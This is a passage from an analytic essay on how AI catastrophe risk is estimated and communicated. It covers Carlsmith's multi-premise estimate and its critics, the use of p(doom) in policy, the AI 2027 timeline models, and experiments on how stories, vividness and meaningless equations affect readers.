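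One problem is that a Trump who has cleared four hurdles is probably a stronger candidate than Silver supposed, and so more likely to clear the fifth. A forecaster who knows this in principle may still adjust too little, because people learn less from imagining a surprise than from experiencing one. People also avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who won't go above 80% for any step will give a ten-step story at most an 11% chance, however likely the steps are. The outcome may also be reachable without some of the listed steps.

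In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5% estimate came mostly from the format, which multiplies the probabilities of separate premises. An author who tries to look reasonably uncertain, and so stays near 50% on each premise, will get about 1.5% from six premises and 12.5% from three. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two.

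Soares then tested the effect on himself. His quick estimates gave a 77% chance of catastrophe on a three-premise version of the argument and 69% on the six-premise version, although he had learned nothing new about AI in between. The eight-point drop is real but small compared with the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%, which Soares attributed mostly to disagreements about AI itself. Carlsmith's own three-premise version also gave about 5%, but he doubted that it removed much bias, because he had already got used to the six-premise figures.

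Carlsmith replied that some claims really do have many parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. But a claim should be divided only where its parts are really separate. If Trump's talent as a campaigner drives the result at several stages, that talent should be a separate premise. Yudkowsky had used Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance of reviving frozen bodies as an "egregious" example. Kaufman answered that all of its figures were already conditional on the earlier steps, and he wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. Another participant in that discussion recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

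*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, in which an author makes an event seem likely by listing many routes to it, overestimating the chance of each a little, and adding the chances up. Ten routes with a 10% chance each add up to 100%, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 65%.

### Guesses as inputs

Another complaint about Carlsmith's estimate is that its six inputs are guesses, so their product is a guess too. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's criticism, because an estimate can be both biased downwards and imprecise. An author who corrects for having too many stages still has to guess the probability of each one, and Soares's 77% depends on judgement as much as Carlsmith's 5% does.

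The errors may not all be in the same direction. Carlsmith mentions two reasons to suspect that the estimate is too high: detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and Carlsmith mostly discusses AI with friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

Uncertainty about the inputs can also make a single figure misleading. Suppose a disaster requires two steps, and a forecaster thinks the true chance of each is equally likely to be 2% or 50%. The average for each step is 26%, and multiplying the averages gives 6.8%. But if the two uncertainties are unrelated, the four equally likely combinations give risks of 0.04%, 1%, 1% and 25%, so the risk is 1% or less in three cases out of four. Bates uses similar reasoning in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* to reach a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and concludes that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.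 Such estimates describe the typical case well, but the forecaster in the two-step example should still use 6.8% when placing a bet, because the combination with a 25% risk is as likely as any of the others.

### Should governments use p(doom)?

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on such figures, though not to researchers publishing them. They think a government that burdens companies by forbidding them to release their AI models openly owes those companies a justification that reasonable people could accept. A tipster at a horse race owes nobody an explanation, since people can ignore the tip.

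In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on the risk of human extinction by 2100. For months, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, tried to persuade each other. The median expert put the risk from AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Even among the experts, a quarter said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Few people changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

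Narayanan and Kapoor think the superforecasters deserve somewhat more trust because of their records, but that no record could show who is right about very rare events. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and a rival who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. The rival therefore exaggerates every remote danger, sometimes enormously. But such dangers make up few of the questions and hardly ever come true, so the exaggeration barely affects the rival's score. Showing reliably that the first forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

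They also think people give these numbers undeserved authority, because experts derive the percentages from vague fears, which is what officials then turn them back into. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that her p(doom) of 15% made her an optimist about technology. Experts were bewildered, since most people would find a 15% chance of catastrophe terrifying.

That story also supports stating numbers. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have discovered how large a risk she had in mind. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked the reviewers of Carlsmith's report for rough probabilities because it considered them better than words like "plausible" or "unlikely". Carlsmith gives the same reason for not just writing "significant risk", and hopes that the numbers will help people disagree productively. Hickman (2024),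 who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique or rare events can be useful in making policy.

An argument in the comments on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* shows how people can correct a probability estimate. Yudkowsky mocked Carlsmith for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI that acts on its own plans. Another commenter checked the report and found that the 80% was for something narrower, strong incentives to build systems with all three of the listed properties. That commenter would have said 90%. Someone else offered to bet against even 90%, proposing that spending of over a billion dollars a year should count as a strong incentive. People can't argue about "significant risk" in such detail, but the percentage was still more precise than the premise,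 so they had to define "strong incentive" before they could bet.

This reply only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, because stating an estimate clearly does not add evidence for it. The reply shows that a government adviser should say "about 5%, and here is why" instead of "a real possibility", but not that 5% is a good enough estimate to justify banning anything. However, a government that does nothing is also relying on a view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Aryeh Englander, commenting at AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the danger were negligible. Englander thought such policies should also have to make sense if the danger were high.

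Another reader pointed out that a p(doom) usually leaves unclear what people are expected to do about the danger, a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth and everyone expected a mission to deflect it, the probability of disaster might be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single percentage doesn't show.

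### The AI 2027 timelines model

Narayanan and Kapoor are more favourable to forecasts of AI milestones, since people can eventually check them. To support the scenario's dates, the AI 2027 team published a model for forecasting when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to outperform the best human programmers. The dates did not come from the model alone, since Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's pace had started out close to Kokotajlo's own median.

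An important input was the time horizon, developed by the research organisation METR, which measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete with a given reliability, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Forecasters have to decide how the horizon will grow. If growth is exponential, each doubling takes the same time. The model also included a substantial probability of superexponential growth, in which each doubling is quicker than the one before.

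The choice between an exponential and a superexponential curve makes a large difference. If AI can do one-hour tasks today and the horizon doubles every six months, it will reach tasks of about 2,000 hours, or a year of a person's work, after 11 doublings, which take five and a half years. If the first doubling takes six months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it will get there in under three and a half years. On this superexponential curve, the doubling times shrink so fast that even infinitely many of them add up to only five years, at which point the horizon is infinite. Both curves may fit a few years of past data fairly well, so the forecast depends heavily on the reasons for preferring one.

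titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, thought those reasons were poor. A computational physicist by training, titotal went through the model's code, which ran to only about 300 lines, and objected that even the option labelled exponential did not produce exponential growth. titotal also considered the team's graphs unjustified and thought that the projections left out important variables. The worry behind the essay was that people were making major life decisions because of such models. Later, a reader of the AI Futures Project blog described a graph circulating online that compared several versions of the forecast, on which one curve carried the label "Original (Erroneous)".

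Others who examined the model disagreed about how much this mattered. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the critique but defends using imperfect models. Its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to nearly zero when trying out the simulation, because the curve looked suspicious. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

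Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, checked titotal's critical essay for errors before it was published. He had released a revised model on 8 June 2025, eleven days before the essay appeared. titotal thought the revision dealt with some of the objections but that most still stood. Lifland defended the model by arguing that even a flawed one lets readers see where an estimate comes from and gives them something to criticize and improve.

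Lifland had not fully trusted the model either. Its median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he set his own at 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. His caution was sensible, but it meant the code's output was more than a year away from what its author believed.

### The replacement model

By January 2026 the team had a new model. Because news reports about it were confusing, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their views had shifted gradually, with no dramatic reversal. They also changed the model's website to open with Kokotajlo's settings instead of Lifland's, to reduce the confusion.

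The new model forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The forecast at first relied on time horizons, but in August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in that method. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people who disagree about superexponential growth get vastly different dates.

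The authors therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They give a simple version that anyone can check. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

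The inputs are again judgements, though with more evidence behind them than Carlsmith's. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Estimates by employees of the AI company Anthropic averaged 4. If the true figure today is 1.2, the same calculation gives the spring of 2029. If it is 2 but the excess over 1 doubles every three and a half months, as the Anthropic surveys suggest, the calculation gives late 2027. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, so the result depends much more on the speed of the trend than on the threshold.

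Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident as a result. The agreement is some evidence for the date, but the same person chose the inputs for all three methods. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may still have favoured values that confirmed what they already believed.

They also corrected an earlier version of the model, which ignored the time needed to retrain AI systems after researchers find a better method and so made some very fast takeoffs seem too likely. They had not been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of them had assumed that nothing would slow it. They now state that every forecast assumes development goes as fast as is technically possible. Anyone who expects new laws or treaties to slow it would therefore expect later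 dates.

In the spring of 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was mid-2028, and the August update moved the team's forecasts slightly earlier. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which Halstead lowered to 60%. The team also compared AI 2027 with events and estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75% of that speed, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. But some parts of the scenario had not happened at all. For example, China had not merged its AI companies' projects into a national effort, and a survey showed no rise in public attention to AI.

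### A tiny chance of saving a vast future

The largest numbers in writing about catastrophe come from multiplying a very small probability by a very large population. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one part in 100 million was worth 100 million of the 10¹⁶ lives the future might hold. A $1 billion project that achieved this would save lives at an average cost of $10 each, which few charities could match. If the project cut the risk by only one part in a trillion, it would save 10,000 lives at an average of $100,000 each. Both reductions are too small to observe, and nobody could use a forecaster's record to choose between them.

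Thorstad has criticized such calculations for their assumptions about population and later dangers. The total of 10¹⁶ requires humanity to survive for ten million centuries with a population that stays at a billion, although birth rates might fall for long periods. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to keep the average risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. A project that makes this century slightly safer does nothing to keep the risk that low in later centuries.

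Suppose instead that every later century carries a 1% risk of extinction. Humanity could then expect to last about 99 more centuries after this one, and the billion-dollar project would save

99 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 990 lives

at about $1 million each. If the risk were 20% per century, the project would save 40. Believing that the future is very dangerous therefore makes it less valuable to survive the present century, which is awkward for authors who argue that the risk is high and that reducing it is worth almost any price.

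They can reply that the danger is temporary, and that a civilisation that survives the next century or two will be safe for a very long time. Even a 1% chance that all later risk disappears would bring the project's value back up to about a million lives. Nearly all of that value then depends on the 1%, which is as hard to justify as the original reduction in risk. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

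A warning about extinction doesn't need to count future generations if the probability is high enough. With about eight billion people alive today, a 1% chance of everyone dying means 80 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk of extinction would justify drastic policies, so they insist on asking where the 1% came from.

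## Experiments on fiction and vivid storytelling

A reader can ask where a report's 1% risk of extinction came from, but may be too absorbed in a novel about the same catastrophe to question the story. Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether stories have this effect by giving people different texts or films and comparing their answers afterwards. Hardly any of the stories were about human extinction, and most were about crime, political oppression, climate change or the everyday harms of AI, so applying the results to writing about catastrophe takes some guesswork.

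### Absorption in a story

Researchers call a reader's absorption in a story narrative transportation. *Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience* describes it as a mixture of attention, mental imagery and strong feeling, especially empathy for the characters. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock developed a widely used questionnaire to measure it in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). Readers report, for example, whether they could picture themselves at the scene.

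In "Murder at the Mall", one of Green and Brock's stories, a psychiatric patient stabs a girl to death in a shopping centre. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs about matters such as violence agreed with the story. In another experiment, Green and Brock asked readers to mark anything that seemed false, and absorbed readers marked less.

The usual explanation for why stories persuade is that absorbed readers argue back less. *Effects of rhetorical devices on audience responses with online videos* lists this and two other proposed causes: the events feel real, and they provoke strong emotions. If the usual explanation is right, readers could miss a weak step in a story that they would have caught in an essay. But the same paper cites studies in which stories had no persuasive effect, or a reversed one.

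People who already fear shopping centres may be more absorbed by a story about a murder in one, so a correlation between absorption and belief doesn't show which caused the other. A better test changes how absorbed people are. Green and Brock did this with reading instructions, and less absorbed readers agreed with the story less. In *Empowering Stories*, researchers gave people a good or a bad review of a story with a strong main character. Good reviews made readers more absorbed, and more absorbed readers felt more strongly that they controlled their own lives. The estimated effect through absorption was 0.21 on a standardised scale, with an uncertainty range of 0.02 to 0.58. The estimate for identification with the main character was similar, at 0.19, so it isn't clear whether absorption or identification mattered.

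### How much stories persuade

Researchers often express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread, so that they can compare effects measured on different scales. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile, which most people would call a small change.

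Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled the results of many studies in *Meta-Analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* and found that stories shifted people towards the story's point of view. The correlations were 0.17 for beliefs and intentions, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.23 for behaviour, though the figure for behaviour came from only five studies. A correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to a difference of roughly 0.35 standard deviations.

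Plain reports can persuade people too, so an author can't use that figure to choose between a story and a report. *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) pooled experiments that compared health messages in story form with messages in other forms. It found a correlation of only 0.063 between story form and persuasion, or about 0.13 standard deviations.

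Results also vary widely around the average. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* re-analyses meta-analyses of experiments that each compared two versions of a message. For each kind of choice, it calculates a prediction interval, the range in which the result of another similar experiment would probably fall. Suppose stories beat reports by 0.13 standard deviations on average, but the prediction interval runs from −0.3 to 0.5. Turning a report into a story would then make it slightly more persuasive on average, but could easily make it less persuasive in a particular case. The paper's full title adds that these choices "can't be counted on", even by authors who know the conditions under which they are supposed to work.

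### Labels and science-fiction settings

Scenario writers often state whether a text is a forecast or fiction to prevent misunderstanding. Green and Brock tested a similar label by presenting the same story to some people as fact and to others as fiction. The label generally did not affect how absorbed readers were or what they believed afterwards. Braddock and Dillard compared fictional with factual stories across many studies and got mixed results.

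A disclaimer on the cover may therefore do little to stop readers from adopting beliefs from a story. Harms advises authors to say which parts they invented. Green and Brock's experiments did not test this, but it might work better than a single label, since a reader who knows that the author researched the computer chips and made up the coup can treat the two differently.

A story's setting seems to matter more than its label. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes experiments in which people who had read a story used information from it to answer general-knowledge questions, even when the information was false. Rapp and colleagues found that readers did this less when the setting was fantastic than when it was ordinary. A strange setting may help people keep fiction apart from what they know about the real world. That separation would be a drawback for a writer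 who has put accurate facts about viruses or computing into a story set in the far future.

A science-fiction setting can also affect how carefully people read. In *The genre effect*, Gavaler and Johnson (2017) gave people a story set either in the present or in a science-fiction world. According to Fenton-Hathaway, who describes the study for a medical humanities site, about 150 volunteers read nearly identical passages of around 1,000 words. A door in the present-day version was an airlock in the science-fiction one, and a diner was a space station's mess hall. Readers of the science-fiction version rated its literary quality lower, put less effort into working out what the characters were thinking, and did worse on a comprehension test. Gavaler thinks they expected a simpler story and read it accordingly.

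In their follow-up, *The literary genre effect*, Gavaler and Johnson (2020) had people read one of two stories that differed by a single word, which determined the genre. The study had 204 participants, according to The Independent's *Scientists behind ‘sci-fi makes you stupid’ study refute original research*. The researchers also told them beforehand to expect a story of either high or low merit. This time the two genres did not differ in rated merit or comprehension, or in how hard readers worked to understand the characters. Science-fiction readers did put more effort into imagining the story's world, and those who made the most effort were also the most engaged.

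The follow-up doesn't refute the earlier experiment, because changing one word makes a text much less like science fiction than setting it on a space station does. But it is a cleaner test of genre, since replacing words throughout a passage changes more than its genre. Readers may have had trouble with the mess hall for reasons unrelated to their opinion of science fiction. Neither result is direct evidence about credibility, because a reader can think a scenario is badly written and still trust it.

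### Dystopian fiction and political violence

The experiments closest in tone to catastrophe writing are about dystopias, stories set under oppressive governments. Jones and Paris (2018) ran three such experiments in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*. Participants rated how far various actions are justified if a government is perceived as unjust, on a slider from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable".

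In the first experiment, 272 American adults recruited online were randomly assigned to one of two dystopias or to a group given no story. The dystopias were *The Hunger Games*, in which a girl becomes the face of a rebellion, and *Divergent*, in which the government controls people's minds. Those given a story read an extract and watched about 17 minutes of film. On a scale of 0 to 100, the group without a story rated armed rebellion 13 on average, the *Hunger Games* group 22 and the *Divergent* group 24.

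Any violent film might have had the same effect, so for the second experiment Jones and Paris recruited 408 students from 28 American colleges and showed some of them fights and car crashes from the *Fast & Furious* films. These clips did not significantly increase support for violence, but *The Hunger Games* again did. Across all three experiments, *The Hunger Games* had the following effects.

| Average score out of 100 | No story | *The Hunger Games* |
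|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience is justified | 74 | 73 |
| Property damage is justified | 28 | 34 |
| Cyber-attacks are justified | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest is justified | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion is justified | 20 | 27 |
| Trust in politicians | 37 | 39 |
| Support for open political debate | 77 | 81 |

The story made people more tolerant of violence but not of peaceful lawbreaking, which most of them already accepted. It did not make them more cynical. Their trust in politics was slightly higher, though the difference could easily be due to chance, so there was no sign of the loss of trust that critics of dark fiction often worry about. Support for open debate rose slightly.

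In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, Jones and Paris describe the rise in the first experiment as about eight percentage points. This figure measures movement along the slider, not how many more people came to favour violence. Even after the film, the average answer stayed well towards the "never" end.

The third experiment compared fiction with news. Of 293 students, some saw *The Hunger Games*, some saw reports and footage of the violent protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014, and some saw nothing. The *Hunger Games* group rated violent protest at 30, the news group at 23, and those who saw nothing at 25. Jones and Paris conclude that fiction is sometimes more powerful than real news. But the clear difference was between the film and news groups. The five-point gap between the film group and those who saw nothing was small enough to be chance, even though Jones and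 Paris used one-tailed tests, which check only for a rise and so make it easier for a rise to count as significant.

Apart from being true, the Thai footage differed from the film in having no climax and no hero. One of the news reports also explained that voters had elected the government and that many people in the countryside supported it, whereas the film leaves little doubt that its government is evil. The students may have been responding to how clearly the rebels were in the right.

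Participants were probably not just trying to please the researchers. When Jones and Paris asked them what the study was for, only two of 973 answers matched a hypothesis. The experiments are good evidence that brief exposure to fiction can change a moral attitude, at least for a few minutes. Jones and Paris did not ask participants how likely they thought a dictatorship was, so the experiments are not evidence about credence.

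### Killer robots

Campaigners for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets call them "killer robots", and opponents of a ban accuse them of using science fiction to scare people. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a 2018 study, which they also described for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of these weapons and which science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several with murderous machines. Half the sample answered the film questions first, which would bring the films to mind before they gave their opinion of the weapons.

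Neither reminding people of the films nor calling the weapons "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that the phrase did not change support for a campaign to ban the weapons. When asked for their reasons, people gave moral and practical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill, and few mentioned science fiction.

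People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than others were, especially if they had answered the film questions first. The order of the questions was random, so its effect is some evidence that films can influence their biggest fans, though it appeared only in this small group. The overall difference between fans and others may exist because people who are uneasy about machines watch more films about them.

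The study doesn't rule out an influence from a lifetime of such films. Almost everyone in the sample had probably heard of the *Terminator*, so a reminder, or a phrase such as "killer robots", may add little to what they already associate with armed machines. The finding is still useful to an author choosing a title, because a borrowed image did not alarm the general public any further.

Robot films can also make people like robots more. Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot & Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, or a comedy about a man who claims to have a time machine. The robot film gave students a clearer idea of what humanlike robots are. Those with a clearer idea felt more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to use one. The pattern held two weeks later. This is one of the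 few experiments here that checked whether an effect lasts, but it was also the smallest, and it measured willingness to use robots, not beliefs about their danger.

### One victim or many

Ward and colleagues tested writing about AI risk more directly in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. They asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia to rate their concern about AI before and after reading one short story. The stories covered biased facial recognition, faked videos, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another about the scale of the problem, with statistics.

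Concern rose after every story, but it rose 0.06 points more after the versions with a single victim. On a scale from 1 to 5, for instance, that would be 1.5% of the range. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016), so a gap this large would be unusual if the two versions had the same effect. With nearly 1,800 participants, though, even a difference too small to notice in conversation can be statistically significant. Readers are only slightly less concerned when an author uses good statistics instead of a single victim.

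Readers found the single-victim versions more vivid, although the caption on one of the post's graphs mistakenly gives the reverse. Ward and colleagues calculate that vividness accounts for about 0.04 of the 0.06 points, and conclude that it fully explains the effect. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimate for the remaining 0.02 is too uncertain to rule out either zero or the full 0.06. How vivid a participant found a story also wasn't randomly assigned, and people who worry easily may picture victims more clearly.

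*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* gives advice that goes further than the experiment. It suggests replacing a thought experiment about an AI told to copy a strawberry with the idea of billions of AI workers earning money to buy more hardware. The replacement might be a better explanation, but it has no named victim, and the study tested neither passage. A commenter on the post warned that stories with too much specific detail can backfire and that such studies are easy to overgeneralise.

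An extinction story could have an identifiable victim only if the author invented one. The most compelling story in the study had an invented victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, while the others drew on news reports. So an invented victim can at least hold readers' attention. But people can picture the crime of killing one person with a nerve agent, and it isn't obvious that the same technique would work for the death of everyone.

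### Stories about the reader's own life

Another way to make a risk vivid is to have readers imagine themselves as its victims. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a system that helps people write a story about their own life under some future event. Participants answer questions about themselves, and linked AI programs use the answers to write an opening and plan what might follow. Participants then continue the story for six or seven minutes, and the system suggests the next few words whenever they pause.

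One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to American science funding. The main group used the system to write about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. The other experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert's story on the same subject, and the other used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

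The main outcome was psychological closeness, meaning how relevant and imaginable the risk felt. The researchers also measured attitudes, such as views on how much the government should spend. The table gives the advantage of the personalised story in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
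| Closeness | Irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes | Irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The effect on closeness was nearly the same in both experiments. At 0.36 standard deviations, it would move a typical reader of the expert's story to about the 64th percentile. Part of the effect was almost guaranteed, because people had just spent six minutes imagining how funding cuts would affect them, and one question was whether they could imagine this clearly.

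The effect on attitudes was much less dependable. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had settled views about science funding, which gets about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. In line with this, the personalised story changed the attitudes of people who knew little about science funding and had almost no effect on those who knew more. But the researchers had also changed the attitude questions between the experiments, and they didn't test their explanation directly.

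Subtracting one comparison from the other gives a rough estimate of the effect of the experts' ordinary stories. Compared with irrelevant writing, they increased closeness by about 0.4 or 0.5 standard deviations in both experiments. They improved attitudes by about 0.13 standard deviations in the satellite experiment and not at all in the science-funding experiment. The science-funding story, about a girl cured of cancer, seems to have made the subject feel closer without making people more willing to pay for it.

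Many participants in the satellite experiment said they had learned something, for example that card payments depend on satellites. Learning this is a good reason to care more about satellite security. But Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the system could make an invented danger feel just as close.

Specific details helped some participants and put others off. In the first experiment, the 14-month wait was among the things participants most often praised and also among those they most often criticised. Some thought no cancer patient would wait that long. Others accepted the wait but didn't believe that funding cuts had caused it. These readers treated each detail as another claim that might be false, which is correct under the conjunction rule. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to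 be believable". Attitudes still changed more in that experiment, so a story can influence a group even when many of its readers find it far-fetched.

Personal stories also distracted people from policy. About 13% of the substantive criticisms in the first experiment came from people who were so absorbed in their own medical problem that they thought less about science funding. An extinction scenario told through one family could have the same effect if readers remember the family but forget what was supposed to prevent the disaster.

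The As-If Machine experiments tested the whole system at once, so they can't show how much the personal details contributed. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) isolated one kind of personalisation. American parents read AI-written letters about climate change, supposedly sent from the future by either their own child or an unnamed person. Presenting the child as the sender made no meaningful difference. In the As-If Machine experiments, the writing itself or the new information may have mattered more than the personal details.

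### Which experiments measured credence

The table below sorts the main experiments by what they measured.

| Experiment | Outcome | Result | Did it measure credence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Brock | Beliefs that fit the story | Absorbed readers agreed more; the fact or fiction label made little difference | Partly |
| Gavaler and Johnson, 2017 | Literary quality and comprehension | Both lower with a science-fiction setting | No |
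| Gavaler and Johnson, 2020 | Literary quality and comprehension | No difference | No |
| Jones and Paris | Attitudes to political violence; trust in politicians | Violence more acceptable; trust unchanged | No |
| Young and Carpenter | Opposition to autonomous weapons | No overall effect | No |
| Ward and colleagues | Concern about AI | 0.06 points higher with one victim | No |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Closeness and policy attitudes | Closeness rose in both experiments, attitudes clearly in one | No |
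| *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* | Empathic concern; perceived uncertainty | Concern rose; uncertainty unchanged | Indirectly |

Green and Brock come closest to measuring credence, but their readers were judging everyday matters they already had some experience with. The climate letters are more relevant to catastrophe. They increased parents' empathic concern but did not change how uncertain climate change seemed to them, the same pattern as in the invented leaflet about the wheat fungus. This is only one experiment, about a danger most Americans had heard of for years, and the paper notes that a single letter may be too little to change deeper beliefs.

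Carroll's students and the forecasters in Istanbul judged how likely events were, but after a short exercise or a single sentence, not a whole story. None of the experiments in the table gave some people a catastrophe story and others a plain account of the same facts, then asked both groups how likely the catastrophe was. For now, a scenario's author can cite evidence that a story may make readers somewhat more worried, but not that it will make them think the disaster more likely.

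## Studies of equations, technical language and precise numbers

In experiments on technical writing, researchers usually take a plain text, insert an equation, a remark about the brain, a chart or a chemical formula that adds no useful information, and test whether readers rate the text more highly. Hardly any of this research concerns catastrophe. The texts cover subjects such as food sharing and cold remedies, and the closest to a global danger are some paragraphs about carbon dioxide.

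### Eriksson's meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics into social science and began to suspect that people there admired mathematics too much. To test this for *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Eriksson recruited 200 American adults through an online marketplace for small tasks and paid them 50 cents each. All reported having a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and 88% had read at least ten research reports.

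Participants judged the abstracts (short summaries) of two well-regarded papers. One was about how islanders in the Torres Strait share the food they catch, and the other about how a criminal record affects black and white Americans looking for work. Eriksson added one sentence to the end of the first abstract for half the participants, and to the end of the second for the rest. It announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation:

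TPP = T₀ − fT₀df² − fTPdf

The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything that the symbols could stand for.

Each participant rated the quality of both pieces of research from 0 to 100. Eriksson subtracted each person's rating of the plain abstract from their rating of the one with the equation. The equation was assigned to one of the two abstracts at random, so a general preference for one paper should roughly cancel out. The last column below gives a 95% range for each average, calculated from the spread of the answers.

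| Area of degree | People | Average gain from the equation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −6 to 3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −6 to 12 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2 to 11 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5 to 22 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 | 2 to 8 |

The overall gain of 4.7 points is small compared with how much people disagreed about the two papers. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 59 people in 100 would have preferred the abstract with the equation, compared with 50 by chance.

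The gap between the scientists and the other groups is unlikely to be due to chance. But sixteen people with medical degrees are too few to show whether doctors resemble physicists or historians, and the ranges for "humanities" and "other" overlap too much to show that education specialists are the easiest to impress. Experience with research papers gave no obvious protection, since participants who had read over 100 reports showed an effect no weaker than those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson presumes that mathematical training helps people to see through a meaningless equation, but acknowledges that the experiment didn't test this. People who choose to study physics may differ from other people in many ways.

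No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment, so the finding depends on one equation, two abstracts and 200 people. Participants rated the quality of the abstracts, but Eriksson didn't ask whether they believed what the abstracts said about food sharing or criminal records.

### Whether the higher rating was a mistake

Readers of the linguistics blog Language Log argued about what the experiment meant. *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames*, a post on the blog, concludes only that irrelevant mathematics sometimes impresses people who don't understand it. The experiment didn't show that this always happens, or that it matters much to how the public receives science.

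One commenter thought that the higher ratings might be just about reasonable. In some fields, abstracts present a surprising result without explaining the method, and readers usually assume that referees have checked the rest. Someone who sees an equation at the end of an abstract about turtle hunting might think that fitting a model to such an unpromising subject would be impressive if it worked. The commenter admitted that the sentence with the equation was odd enough to make readers suspicious. Another commenter pointed out that the equation was sound mathematics from a different paper, and that only someone familiar with psychology would know where "sequential effects" came from.

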